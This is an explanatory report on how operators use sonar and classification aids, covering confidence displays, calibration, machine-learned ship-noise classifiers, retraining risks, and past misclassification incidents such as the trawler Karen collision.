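Suppose instead that the voice rose on 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. A student who rejected the advice whenever the voice rose would have a d' of 1.68, lower than the students achieved with the monotone voice. If those students combined the voice cue optimally with their own judgement, their d' would be about 2.45, by the approximation for yes/no cues given earlier. Even that figure assumes that errors in the voice cue are unrelated to the student's errors, which is unlikely in sonar.

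SAM's errors were also predictable without the voice. The published accuracy figures imply that SAM was always right in clear weather, always wrong in fog, and, in haze, right about near ships and wrong about distant ones. The researchers had told every student that SAM performed poorly in haze and fog, especially at long range. Students with the monotone voice still improved little, if at all, over the 96 ships. A sonar supervisor who knows that an aid performs badly in noisy straits may similarly fail to apply that knowledge to each contact, and a reminder on the display might help.

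### Showing the aid's reasons

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) tested whether people use advice better when they can see how an aid produced it (*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*). Their 193 participants, mostly students, chose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send to a search area. They weighed each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery, and adjusted for hazards such as thunderstorms. An aid recommended one vehicle, but sometimes left out a hazard or miscalculated its effect.

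All participants saw the aid's final scores for both vehicles, and half also saw its workings, including each hazard it had counted. The aid was fully correct on 65% of the 120 missions for half of each group, and on 90% for the rest. The researchers described the aid only as "reasonably" or "highly" reliable, and gave feedback after every mission.

Seeing the aid's workings helped people accept good advice. They scored 94% on average with the workings and 88% without them (partial eta squared 0.13). Without the workings, people with the less reliable aid scored 1.06 standard deviations lower than those with the more reliable one, but with the workings the gap was small and not statistically significant. Gegoff and colleagues concluded that showing the workings had removed the extra disuse that an unreliable aid causes. Their scoring makes this less certain, because it also counted people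 as failing if they accepted the right vehicle but misjudged whether the aid's figures were accurate, which isn't disuse.

Seeing the workings did not help people reject bad advice from the more reliable aid. They rejected 65% of its wrong recommendations with the workings and 67% without them. People who saw the less reliable aid's workings rejected more of its wrong recommendations (76%), probably because they checked its advice more carefully. Gegoff and colleagues could not tell whether people shown the more reliable aid's workings had skipped them or looked without understanding them. People with the workings decided faster, in 13.5 seconds instead of 18.0, but did not report more trust.

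*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports a similar pattern. In it, 131 students did the same kind of task with an aid that was right 75% of the time, completing 100 missions with detailed workings and 100 with much less information. The detailed workings increased acceptance of right advice (partial eta squared 0.34) and overall sensitivity (0.16), but again did not affect rejection of wrong advice.

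In both experiments, transparency helped least with the error that matters most when an aid recommends an attack. The tasks also suited transparency unusually well, because anyone could find a missing hazard or a wrong sum by comparing the aid's workings with the map. A sonar operator told that an aid relied on a particular tonal must still judge whether the tonal is real, which ship it comes from and what else could have produced it. Showing the aid's reasons may help less when checking them requires the same difficult judgement as classifying the contact.

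### Showing confidence case by case

The 2024 experiment also tested confidence labels. About half the students saw each recommendation labelled "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", which the researchers explained meant 90% and 60%. Each label appeared on about half the missions. The labels had no overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust, and did not make the workings more useful.

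The students used the labels. When the label was "highly confident", they accepted more of the aid's correct advice and rejected less of its wrong advice (partial eta squared 0.23 for each). Their ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice did not change significantly.

An ideal user would have done much the same. Suppose a user has evidence of their own, with a d' of 1.5, about whether each recommendation is right, and sets their threshold to be correct as often as possible:

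| What the user knows | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the average (75% right) | 93% | 49% | 82.5% |
| "Somewhat confident" (60% right) | 85% | 32% | 78.1% |
| "Highly confident" (90% right) | 99% | 76% | 91.2% |

With the labels, this user would be correct 84.7% of the time on average, about two percentage points more than without them. The experiment could easily have missed a gain that small. The labels add little because even "somewhat confident" advice is more likely to be right than wrong, so a user with no other evidence should accept it anyway.

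Confidence labels are more useful when low confidence means that the advice is probably wrong. The 2024 paper describes a study by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots used an aid to deal with ice on an aircraft. The aid was right 89% of the time when it showed high confidence and 25% of the time when it showed low confidence. Pilots who saw this changing confidence followed wrong advice less often than pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability. Many said they rejected all low-confidence advice, which was a good rule on average but meant rejecting the quarter that was right.

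In Spain's radar experiment, students raised more false alarms when the aid stated higher confidence. The aid always reported that a target could be present, with a stated confidence of 25%, 50% or 75%. Students raised false alarms on 36%, 48% and 63% of the images without targets, respectively (partial eta squared 0.55). Because the stated confidence was accurate and the students could make out very little in the images (average d' of about 0.3), this increase was not necessarily a harmful side effect.

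Students won or lost one point per image, so their best strategy was close to always reporting a target when the display showed 75% confidence and never reporting one when it showed 25%. Doing exactly that would have made them right 75% of the time at both levels. Instead, they roughly matched the display's percentages, reporting targets in 75% of the images at the higher level and 36% at the lower one. The published averages suggest that they were right about 69% of the time at the higher level and 57% at the lower one.

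Spain found that aided students discriminated targets no better than unaided students (d' of 0.29 and 0.31). These figures seem to average scores from within each confidence level. If so, they leave out the display's main benefit, which is to separate images that probably contain a target from those that probably don't.

The display's wording may have contributed to the students' mistakes. Many said they thought the aid was wrong when it showed 25%, although 25% meant a 75% chance that no target was present. Spain suggests that the display should have stated 75% confidence that there was no target. Similarly, a sonar operator may read "20% submarine" as a bad guess that the contact is a submarine, when it is fairly good evidence that the contact is something else.

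### Alerts with more than two levels

A likelihood display grades its alerts, for example as red, amber or green, instead of giving a yes or no. The designer does this by adding a second threshold. Take the mine-hunting aid from earlier at its strict setting, with 100 mines among 100,000 contacts. Suppose the designer keeps the existing threshold for amber and adds a much stricter one for red, which only 0.135% of harmless objects pass. If the evidence follows the usual normal curves, the results would be:

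| Display | Contacts | Mines among them | Chance that a contact is a mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 150 | 15 | 10% |
| Amber | 11,916 | 63 | 0.5% |
| Unmarked | 87,934 | 22 | 0.025% |

Grading the alerts doesn't help the aid find more mines, but it shows the crew which contacts to check first. At one minute each, checking the red contacts takes two and a half hours and covers 15 mines. The same time spent on ungraded alerts would cover about one. However, operators may stop checking amber contacts, which include 63 of the 78 mines the aid has marked, and so reduce the graded display to a yes/no alarm with a very high threshold.

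Results are mixed on whether this extra information helps people. The 2024 paper cites two studies by Wiczorek and colleagues in which graded alarms worked better than yes/no alarms, and suggests this was because participants had a second task and less time to check. But in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, participants also had two tasks and did no better with three alert levels than with two. In a 2019 follow-up to their colour experiments, Bartlett and McCarley showed the aid's certainty as a percentage or as odds such as 39:1, but neither improved people's use of the aid.

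In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026), a graded aid sometimes seemed to be worse than a yes/no one. Students searched X-ray images of bags for weapons and other forbidden items, which appeared in 30% of the images. The yes/no aid displayed "Danger" or "Safe", and the graded aid added "Warning" and "Possible safe". Each student used both aids at one level of reliability, 70%, 80% or 90%, and knew which level it was.

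At 70% and 80% reliability, the two versions did not differ significantly. At 90%, students had a d' of about 2.8 with the yes/no version but 1.87 with the graded one, well below the aid's 2.56. The interaction between reliability and alert type was very large (partial eta squared 0.48), but each reliability group had only six students.

The less certain messages are unlikely to explain the whole drop. At 90% reliability, they appeared on only about 16 images in 100. If the students' thresholds were neutral, the drop in d' would mean about ten extra mistakes per 100 images. To make that many, the students would have had to get most of those 16 wrong, or do worse even on the images with a plain "Danger" or "Safe". Chance differences among six people may account for much of the result, so it is weak evidence against graded alerts.

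### When the stated confidence is wrong

These displays rely on the confidence figure being accurate. Model calibration is the match between an aid's stated confidence and how often it is right, and it can be poor even when the operator uses the figure sensibly. Suppose that "highly confident" advice is right 75% of the time, not 90%. The ideal user in the earlier example would still accept 76% of the wrong advice, because the label would lead them to reject advice only on strong contrary evidence. Out of every 100 recommendations, that user would accept about 19 wrong ones, compared with about 8 if the label were accurate and about 12 if the user knew the true figure.

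Spain's students acted on a false reputation, so operators would probably act on a false confidence figure too. Carter and colleagues' result is more reassuring, because their random inflection carried no information and did no measurable harm. But nobody had told Carter's students that the inflection meant anything, and they learned the correct answer after every ship. A sonar crew might read in the manual that the aid is right 90% of the time when it shows 90% confidence, and never find out if that is false.

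Overconfidence and underconfidence also cause different errors. An aid that shows 95% confidence when it mistakes a trawler for a submarine encourages the crew to accept the mistake. An aid that shows 55% confidence for labels that are nearly always right makes the crew waste time on checks and may lead them to reject a correct warning. A trust questionnaire would be a poor way to detect either problem, since the crew may be satisfied with the display.

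### Does an "uncertain" category help?

An aid could avoid some false precision by labelling doubtful contacts "uncertain". This gives operators a reason to look again, but they may also use the label for contacts they should treat as threats.

Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026), in *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, studied a task with this category but no AI aid. They analysed the results of 35 people, nearly all students, who classified vessels on a surveillance map. Each vessel had seven features, such as whether its identification system was on, and each suspicious feature appeared as a red square. A vessel with up to two red squares was friendly, one with three or four was uncertain, and one with five or more was suspect. The features changed during each 12-minute scenario, so participants had to keep checking them.

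| Scenario | Friendly vessels classified correctly | Uncertain vessels classified correctly | Suspect vessels classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 97.8% | 76.7% | 72.7% |
| A | 97.5% | 70.9% | 71.4% |
| B | 95.7% | 75.0% | 59.6% |
| C | 96.9% | 83.3% | 74.8% |

Schulze and colleagues report that participants misclassified the uncertain category most often. Most errors involved that category, but in three of the four scenarios participants misclassified a larger share of the suspect vessels than of the uncertain ones. When they erred, they usually chose the less threatening label, calling suspect vessels uncertain and uncertain vessels friendly. When they called a vessel suspect, they were right at least 90% of the time.

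The researchers interpret this as caution about raising the alarm. Missing a red square, or failing to notice that a feature had changed, could produce the same pattern. The rule also makes the middle category easier to get wrong, because miscounting by one square can move any uncertain vessel into another category. A vessel with no red squares, or with all seven, can still be classified correctly after a small counting error.

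The results don't show how well operators would respond to an aid that labels a contact "uncertain". That label would mean the aid has not classified the contact, but in this task "uncertain" was a correct answer with a fixed definition. Schulze and colleagues plan to add an aid called Cognitive Shadow, which learns from experts' decisions and estimates how reliable its own advice is in each situation.

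At sea, an "uncertain" label may help the crew catch a mistake before anyone acts on it, if it leads them to listen again or use another sensor. But they may miss a submarine if the label leads them to give the contact lower priority. Showing the probability alongside the label would also be safer, because a 20% chance of a submarine and an 80% chance could both count as uncertain.

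## What is different about aids built with machine learning?

People wrote the rules for the older aids described earlier. SoCS encoded the reasoning of expert analysts, and Horizon worked from hand-built lists of vessel attributes. Engineers build a learned classifier by giving it thousands of labelled recordings and adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Nobody writes down what distinguishes a tanker from a cargo ship, so an operator who doubts a classification has no rule to inspect.

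### From recording to label

*Multi-Spectrogram Test-Time Adaptation* (Hu, Ding and Jiang, 2026) describes a recent example. The software cuts a hydrophone recording into five-second clips and turns each clip into four kinds of spectrogram, which are pictures of how the sound's energy varies with frequency and time. Two show the general shape of the spectrum and its fine detail at low frequencies. The other two are versions of the lofargram and DEMON displays that sonar operators read.

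A neural network then processes the pictures. Its early layers slide small grids of numbers, called filters, across a picture to pick out local patterns such as a steady line, and later layers combine these patterns. The last layer produces one score for each ship type. A formula called softmax converts the scores, z, into percentages:

p(type i) = e^(zᵢ) / (sum of e^(z) over all types)

Suppose the scores are 3.0 for cargo ship, 2.0 for tanker, 0.5 for tug and 0 for passenger ship. Softmax gives 67%, 25%, 5% and 3%, so the aid displays "cargo ship, 67%". Softmax always divides 100% among these four classes, even if the sound came from a submarine or a whale. Designers can have the aid give no label when the top percentage, or some other measure of how familiar the clip is, falls below a threshold.

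### Where the labels come from

Most public datasets take their labels from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the radio signal in which ships broadcast their identity, type and position. DeepShip, one of the two most widely used datasets, holds 47 hours of sound from 265 ships near Vancouver. According to *Linear probing enables Ship-Radiated Noise recognition with pretrained audio embeddings* (2026), its makers labelled recordings of single ships within two kilometres of a hydrophone. DeepShip's four labels are cargo ship, tanker, tug and passenger ship. The other widely used dataset, ShipsEar, holds about three hours of sound recorded near the port of Vigo in Spain.

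AIS labels can be wrong about what the hydrophone picked up. Spadon, Renaud and Aravindan (2026), in *When Big Data Becomes a Curse*, used AIS to label 908,072 recordings from Atlantic Canada. They point out that a label shows that a ship reported a position within 50 kilometres, not that the ship was audible. Vessels that don't broadcast AIS leave no label.

A submerged submarine on patrol does not broadcast its position, so this method cannot label one, and navies keep recordings of their own submarines secret. That is probably why public data contains almost no hostile submarines. The published accuracy figures therefore mostly measure how well software distinguishes between types of merchant ship.

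### Ships the model has met before

Some of those figures are very high. In *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification*, Soti, Sone and colleagues (2026) got 99.1% accuracy on ShipsEar with a small network, but they didn't trust the result because their copy of the dataset came already cut into five-second clips, with no record of which clips came from the same recording. Neighbouring clips could therefore have ended up in both the training and test sets. An earlier team that kept each recording entirely within one set got only 64% to 70% on ShipsEar, though with different networks.

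Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026), in *UniqueShip*, measured the effect of this leakage by training the same kind of network twice on each of three datasets. They split clips or recordings at random between training and testing the first time, and confined each ship to one or the other the second time. One dataset was their own, UniqueShip, which has 4,218 ships.

| Dataset | Accuracy with the same ships in training and test | Accuracy with different ships |
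|---|---|---|
| DeepShip | 71% | 59% |
| VTUAD | 89% | 42% |
| UniqueShip | 83% | 67% |

With a random split, a network can score well by recognising individual ships. Keeping recordings apart does not fully prevent this, because a ship may have several recordings. Hu and colleagues separated DeepShip by recording and then found that 74% of the test recordings they could match to a name came from ships that were also in the training set. Their system classified 87.9% of clips correctly for those ships and 65.1% for new ships of the same types. Soti and colleagues' best DeepShip result, a macro F1 of 0.72, also comes from a split by recording, so it may be too high for new ships. (F1 combines the share of a type's clips that the model finds with the share of its labels for that type that are right, and macro F1 averages this over the types.)

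Readers often cannot tell how researchers obtained a published score. *DEMONet* (2024) notes that most earlier studies did not disclose how they divided their data. When Soti and colleagues tried to reproduce a published accuracy of 95% on DeepShip, they got 62%. They could not explain the gap because the original description left out too many details.

Recognising an individual ship from its noise is hard when the ship returns on another day. In *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise*, Tyagi (2026) tested a network on 40 ships, comparing each recording only with recordings of other passages. The network ranked the right ship first 25% of the time, compared with 26% for an automated version of traditional tonal matching and 35% for the two combined. Duplicate recordings of the same passage had inflated earlier scores by 16 to 21 percentage points. Tyagi concludes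 that such software can give an analyst a shortlist but cannot identify a ship.

More data would improve accuracy, mainly if it came from more ships. In Hashemi and colleagues' tests, doubling the number of ships raised accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, while doubling the hours of sound raised it by about one point. If that trend continued, raising accuracy from 67% to 80% would take recordings of well over 100,000 ships. Far fewer submarines than that exist, so no navy could record enough hostile ones.

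### New waters and longer ranges

A model's accuracy usually falls when it is used in a new setting. A single network that Hu and colleagues trained on the DeepShip dataset correctly classified 68.8% of known ships in other DeepShip recordings, even with simulated changes in sensors and noise, but only 46.9% in a second dataset, ShipsEar. The two results are not exactly comparable, because the network chose among three ship types in the first test and four in the second. Their full system, which averages several networks and adjusts to the incoming sound, scored 78.5% and 74.8% on the same tests. Much of the loss can therefore be recovered, at least between these two datasets.

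Spadon and colleagues studied the simpler task of telling whether a recording had a ship nearby. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random recording with a ship scores higher than a random one without, so guessing gives 0.5. Their classifier's AUC was 0.66 when they split the recordings at random into training and test sets, and 0.61 when they tested it on listening stations absent from training. The drop is small, but performance was already poor on the random split. The classifier used only five basic measurements of each recording, and a better one might do well on both tests.

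The effect of range on accuracy is largely unknown. Hashemi and colleagues found that a ship's distance barely helped predict whether their network would classify a clip correctly, whereas its length and speed helped a good deal. But every ship was within two kilometres of the hydrophone. A submarine crew wants to classify contacts much farther away, where the sea has weakened and distorted the sound more.

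### Sounds outside the training data

A crew needs the aid to detect when a contact fits none of the types it was trained on. Hu and colleagues tested this by leaving one DeepShip type out of the training data at a time. A standard measure of familiarity barely separated the missing type from the others, with an AUC of 0.56. Their full system reached 0.67 for the missing type and 0.98 for plain background noise.

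| Test clips | Share the full system rejected as unfamiliar |
|---|---|
| Known type, ship in the training data | 30% |
| Known type, new ship | 45% |
| Type missing from the training data | 58% |

If a ship is new to the model, a rejection therefore multiplies the odds that its type is also new by 58/45, or about 1.3. By comparison, an alert from the mine-hunting aid discussed earlier multiplied the odds of a mine by 6.5 at its strict setting. Most harmless ships in unfamiliar waters will also be new to the model, so a crew there could learn very little from a rejection.

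The system labeled the other 42% of clips from missing types as a known type. Merchant-ship data can't show whether a submarine would be easier or harder to reject than a tanker. It might be easier because its machinery differs more from a cargo ship's, or harder because it is quieter and the recording contains less of its sound.

### Measuring calibration

Researchers usually measure model calibration with the expected calibration error, or ECE. As *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) sets out, they sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

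ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose an aid labels 100 contacts:

| Confidence shown | Contacts | Labels that were right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 51 | 85% | 0.10 |
| 60% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.08. On average, the confidence shown differs from the aid's actual accuracy by eight percentage points.

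An aid can have a low ECE and still have serious problems. This aid is right on 77 of the 100 contacts, so if it showed 77% every time, its ECE would be zero, but the percentages would not help the operator decide which labels to check. Rare targets also have little effect on ECE. If one contact in 1,000 is a submarine, calling every submarine a merchant ship with 99% confidence adds at most about 0.001 to an aid's ECE. Calculating the calibration error separately for each class would reveal this problem, but only if the test data included enough submarines.

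Hu, Hashemi, Soti and their colleagues report no ECE for ship noise, but Ruiz, Castellote and colleagues (2026) report one for a similar task in *Efficient Passive Acoustic Monitoring of Killer Whales*. They trained a network to assign killer whale calls from hydrophones to one of five populations. Its ECE was 0.059. Temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by a constant before the softmax step, reduced this to 0.011. In the cargo ship example, dividing by 2 would lower the confidence from 67% to 47% without changing the label. Ruiz and colleagues chose their constant, 4.54, on the same data they used to measure the improvement, so 0.011 is probably too low.

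Calibration can also fail when an aid moves to a place with more or fewer targets. Ships were nearby in 99.8% of recordings at one of Spadon and colleagues' deployments and in 0.5% at another. If evidence justifies 80% confidence that a ship is nearby when half the recordings contain one, the same evidence justifies only about 2% confidence when one in 200 does. An aid that keeps showing 80% will mislead its users, even if it still distinguishes recordings with ships from those without as well as before.

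### Letting the aid decline to answer

An aid that abstains gives no label when its confidence is low. Ruiz and colleagues set the confidence threshold at about 93%. The network then labelled 77% of the calls whose population was known, and its macro F1 on those rose from 0.958 to 0.997. But it also labelled 65% of the calls that human annotators had left unassigned, though some of those may have been identifiable.

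Abstention worked well on sonar images in Orescanin, Olson and colleagues' *Classification of Imaging Artifacts in Synthetic Aperture Sonar With Bayesian Deep Learning*. Their network detects faults in seabed images, such as blurring caused by using the wrong speed of sound. It makes many predictions for each patch of seabed, randomly varying its internal numbers each time, and combines the predictions to estimate its uncertainty. Setting aside the most uncertain 20% of patches raised F1 from 0.92 to 0.98.

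Because the four classes were equally common, F1 is close to plain accuracy here. The discarded fifth of the answers would then have contained about 80% of the errors. An operator checking those patches would find a mistake in about one of every three, which is a good use of time. But the patches came from the same 25 images as the training data, so the benefit may be smaller on a new seabed.

### Errors that look like normal answers

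A broken hydrophone often causes silence, a hum or a blank strip on the display, but a learned classifier that fails still produces a normal-looking label and percentage. If a replacement hydrophone responds differently to some frequencies, an operator may adapt after listening for a while, but the classifier may start mislabelling ships without any sign of a change on the screen.

Recording equipment can strongly affect the data. Spadon and colleagues' software used five measurements of each recording to identify which of two hydrophone models had made it. It was 74% accurate when AIS showed ships nearby and 86% accurate when AIS showed none. The hydrophones mostly changed between seasons, so part of this accuracy may reflect other differences between the two years. Either way, a classifier can learn such cues during training and rely on them instead of the ship's own noise.

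Ordinary classifiers give no explanation that would expose this. *From Signals to Evidence* (2026) criticizes their outputs for not showing which acoustic structures support a decision. Soti and colleagues used a method called Grad-CAM to find which frequencies mattered to their network. Its "passenger ship" labels depended mostly on very low frequencies, and its "tug" labels on somewhat higher ones. These findings are averages over correct answers only, so they wouldn't help an operator work out why a particular label was wrong.

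### Errors the operator shares

The classifier and the operator usually work from the same sound. Hu and colleagues' software even uses lofargram and DEMON images, as operators do. If noise hides a submarine's only strong tonal, both may miss it. When their errors are correlated like this, the operator's agreement adds little evidence that the classifier is right.

None of these studies measured how often networks and sonar operators make the same errors. Hashemi and colleagues' network most often confused cargo ships with tankers, and a person might well do the same. But a network that relies on a hydrophone's quirks will make mistakes that a person would not, and an experienced listener could catch some of them. Shared errors are probably most common for faint contacts, which give both the network and the operator little information. For these, checking whether the bearing changes too fast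 for a distant ship, or looking through the periscope, would be more useful than listening to the same few seconds again.

### Experience that goes out of date

Operators gradually learn where an aid fails, but retraining can change this overnight. Ruiz and colleagues took their killer whale detector to Puget Sound, near Seattle, and retrained it in stages. They tested each version on the same clips:

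| Version | Whale clips found, out of 100 | False alarms over the same period |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75 | 197 |
| After the first retraining | 38 | 0 |
| After further retraining | 62 | 1 or 2 |

An operator using the original version would have learned to doubt its alerts, because nearly three in four were false. After the first retraining, every alert was real, but the detector missed most of the whales. An operator who kept the old habits would then dismiss real alerts and assume too readily that no alert meant no whale. The detector's behavior changed again in the next version.

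After an update, operators can relearn an aid's weaknesses only from contacts whose identity is later confirmed. In a study by Manzey and colleagues, students needed about 20 correct diagnoses to regain their trust after one error, but a sonar crew might not get 20 confirmed submarines between updates, or in a whole career. Even if the crew hears that overall accuracy has changed, they won't know from that which kinds of contact the new version gets wrong.

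### When accepted labels become training data

Retraining requires new labels, and the easiest way to get them is from the people already using the aid. In Puget Sound, the detector flagged clips, experts confirmed the ones that contained killer whales, and Ruiz and colleagues combined the confirmed clips with samples of the original training data to train the next version. That version then flagged more clips for the experts.

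This improved the detector considerably, but nobody reviewed the audio it had not flagged. Calls it missed therefore could not become training examples, and the next version might miss similar calls. The test clips also came from the first version's detections, so testing could not reveal the missed calls either. Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge that finding them would require people to check the continuous recording.

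Mistakes that operators accept cause a different problem when they are used to train the next version of the aid. Suppose an aid labels 1,000 contacts "merchant ship" and 100 of them are really trawlers. If operators accept right and wrong labels at the same rates as the alert mine hunters in the fatigue study, they will accept 702 of the 900 correct labels and 27 of the 100 wrong ones. Their review cuts the share of wrong labels from 10% to under 4%, but the 27 remaining trawlers are ones that sounded like merchant ships to both the aid and a person. Training on them makes the next version more confident in the same mistake, which may persuade more operators to accept it. If the engineers also test the new version against accepted labels, they will count the mistake as a correct answer.

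If operators accept every label without checking, all 100 errors go into the training data, and the engineers may believe that people have verified the labels. Automation bias then affects later crews as well as the one that skipped the checks.

A model that retrains without human labels can also drift. Part of Hu and colleagues' system retrains itself at sea on its own most confident answers. When they gave this part half the weight in classification, the system's overall score fell from 54.0 to 50.8, because the self-trained part drifted towards the type of whichever ship was passing. They kept its weight small and used networks that never change after training to decide which sounds to reject as unfamiliar.

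### Systems in trials in 2026

Navies are already testing learned aids, though public reports of these trials consist mostly of makers' claims. Naval News' *VOYANT Demonstrates Software-Defined Approach to Strengthen ASW Operations* (2026) reprints a press release about a British project in which Voyant, a software company, added tracking software to the Royal Navy's S2087 sonar. The results feed an AI decision aid from another company, Mind Foundry. Voyant states that its software increases confidence in target classification, which is an improvement only if accuracy also rises, but the company gives no measurements.

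*US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026) describes SensorMAX, a Lockheed Martin system that can be retrained during operations. The US Navy tested it in July at the Rim of the Pacific exercise (RIMPAC) near Hawaii. Helicopters dropped sonobuoys, which are floating listening devices, and SensorMAX analysed the sound and helped the crews identify targets. When a new target appeared, operators on the ground labelled its sound, retrained the model and sent a small update to the helicopter by encrypted radio link.

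According to Lockheed Martin, each retraining takes less than five minutes, and a crew can monitor eight sonobuoys at once, twice as many as before. Peck gives no hit rate, false alarm rate or calibration figure, and doesn't describe how anyone checked an update before the helicopter received it.

Fast retraining is plausible and could be very useful to a crew that has just lost contact with a submarine and wants to recognise it an hour later in the same water. Published results suggest that learned classifiers perform best in these conditions, when they have trained on the vessel and the surroundings have changed little. Recognising the submarine an hour later would therefore not show that the model could recognise it a month later, or recognise another submarine of the same class.

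The arrangement also means that the risks of retraining can arise within a single mission. If ground operators mislabel a sound, the aid could repeat the error within minutes, and the aircrew would see it as the aid's own classification of the next similar sound. The aircrew would also be using a model that had changed since take-off. Unless someone told them what the new label was based on, they might treat the aid's agreement with the ground operators as independent confirmation.

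## What happened at sea when contacts were misclassified?

In the best-documented cases of serious sonar misclassification, crews classified the sound themselves, without software. These cases are therefore examples of human error rather than automation bias. They still matter for judging aids because the fair comparison for an aid is how well the crew performs without it, not perfection.

### A trawler taken for a merchant ship

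On 15 April 2015, a submerged Royal Navy submarine was heading south through the Irish Sea at 10 knots. It was deep enough to pass under any merchant ship, but a trawler's net and cables could still catch it. At 15:56 the sonar operators picked up a new contact that other vessels had been masking. They analysed its shaft speed, propeller and general sound, and heard no trawl noise, the sound of nets and cables moving through the water or along the seabed. The command team classified the contact as a small merchant vessel, mainly because of this lack of trawl noise.

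The Karen, a 19-metre trawler with four men aboard, was fishing for prawns at 2.8 knots when a submarine that had misclassified it snagged its gear. The submarine dragged the trawler backwards at about 7 knots, pulling its stern under water until a cable snapped. The crew survived. The Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Report on the investigation of the collision between the stern trawler Karen* (2016) reconstructs the events but does not mention any software that classified contacts.

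The wrong label also led the team to put the Karen in the wrong place. Passive sonar gives only a bearing, so a team estimates range by finding a course and speed that fit the way the bearing changes. The same bearings fitted a trawler at 2.8 knots close by and a merchant ship at 10 knots farther away. Because the team assumed a merchant ship's speed, they overestimated the range. They could not use that range to check the classification because it was based on the same assumption.

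A merchant ship was an unlikely answer in those waters. In the half hour before the collision, AIS signals showed 40 fishing vessels, a ferry, six other merchant vessels and a fisheries research ship. A separate monitoring system showed 21 more fishing vessels, making 61 fishing vessels to 7 merchant ones. If merchant vessels never make trawl noise, the chance that a contact without it is a merchant vessel depends on how reliably the operators can hear it from fishing vessels:

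| Share of fishing vessels whose trawl noise the operators would hear | Chance that a contact without trawl noise is a merchant vessel |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 19% |
| 80% | 36% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 99% | 92% |

Even if the operators could hear trawl noise from 80% of fishing vessels, a contact with no audible trawl noise would still more likely be a fishing vessel than a merchant ship. The share they could hear was probably much lower, because the investigators thought the noise of so many vessels close together would have drowned out such sounds. The calculation leaves out what the operators learned from the shaft and propeller, which might have made either classification more likely.

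The Royal Navy's review concluded that its training had probably led sonar teams to think they would always hear trawl noise from a vessel that was fishing. A deep submarine cannot receive AIS, but its headquarters ashore could have sent regular updates. AIS data from one and two days earlier showed similar traffic, so the crew could also have learned what to expect before they arrived.

The Marine Accident Investigation Branch attributed the error partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence in favour of what one already believes or wants. The investigators argued that the command team wanted the contacts to be merchant ships because merchant ships posed no danger to a deep submarine. Navy rules required a submarine to stay 4,000 yards from any possible fishing vessel or return to periscope depth. There were so many fishing vessels that a submarine could not have stayed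 deep on that route without breaking the rule.

This explanation is plausible, but the investigators had to infer the motive because the Navy refused them access to the commanding officer and crew and gave them only a declassified summary of its review. Poor training could have produced the same error without wishful thinking, and the investigators also thought the crew had more contacts than they could handle at that speed.

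### How the error survived the collision

About five minutes after the collision, the chief petty officer in charge of the sonar team reported an unusual noise. The command team had already decided that the nearby vessel could not be in danger, and they concluded that a tile had come off the hull. Later analysis showed that the submarine had recorded the sounds of the Karen's propulsion stopping, one cable running out and the other snapping.

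The commanding officer realised what had happened about three hours later, when a message from shore described the incident. He continued the passage without reporting it. On 20 April the Navy told investigators that no British or NATO submarine had been within 50 nautical miles. The government admitted the submarine's involvement on 7 September, nearly five months after the collision. By then the investigators had circulated a draft report concluding that a submarine was the only credible explanation.

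The Navy had made a similar mistake in November 1990, when the submarine HMS Trenchant caught the gear of the trawler Antares off the Scottish island of Arran. The Antares capsized and all four of its crew died. In that case too, the command team had heard no trawl noise and assumed that the vessel was not fishing.

According to the Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Collision between pelagic trawler Antares and trafalgar-class submarine HMS Trenchant* (1992), people in the control room heard banging and assumed that they had snagged a trawl. The submarine rose to periscope depth, and they saw two fishing vessels apparently working normally. That was reassuring, but it did not rule out a third vessel that had sunk. A sonar operator had heard an unusual noise, probably the Antares sinking, and the trawler's sonar contact had disappeared, but nobody connected the two. The submarine surfaced,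 cleared the wires from its hull and went back to its exercise.

The Navy introduced its code for avoiding fishing vessels, including the 4,000-yard rule, in response to this accident. But the rule protected a trawler only if the crew classified it as a possible fishing vessel, and in 2015 the crew misclassified most of the trawlers. In a later review, the Navy accepted that the submarine, which was too deep to check contacts visually, should have treated the Karen as a fishing vessel. A crew that treats a doubtful contact as a fishing vessel doesn't need to classify it correctly to avoid it.

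### Twenty-six torpedoes in the Gulf of Tonkin

On the night of 4 August 1964, the US destroyers Maddox and Turner Joy reported that North Vietnamese boats were firing torpedoes at them in the Gulf of Tonkin. *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, Robert Hanyok's history for the US National Security Agency, concluded from intercepted messages that no attack took place. North Vietnam's navy was busy salvaging two boats damaged in a real attack on the Maddox two days earlier.

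The destroyers' crews had good reason to expect another attack. There had been one on 2 August, and that evening they had received an intelligence warning that boats might be about to strike. Then a radar contact seemed to approach the Maddox at nearly 40 knots and turn away. The crew of the combat information centre, where a warship brings its sensor reports together, thought the boat had turned after launching a torpedo. According to Hanyok, the sonar operator had noticed a spike of noise but did not report it as a torpedo, and it was the centre's crew who classified it as one. The apparent launch was from more than 6,000 yards, although North Vietnamese tactics called for launching within 1,000.

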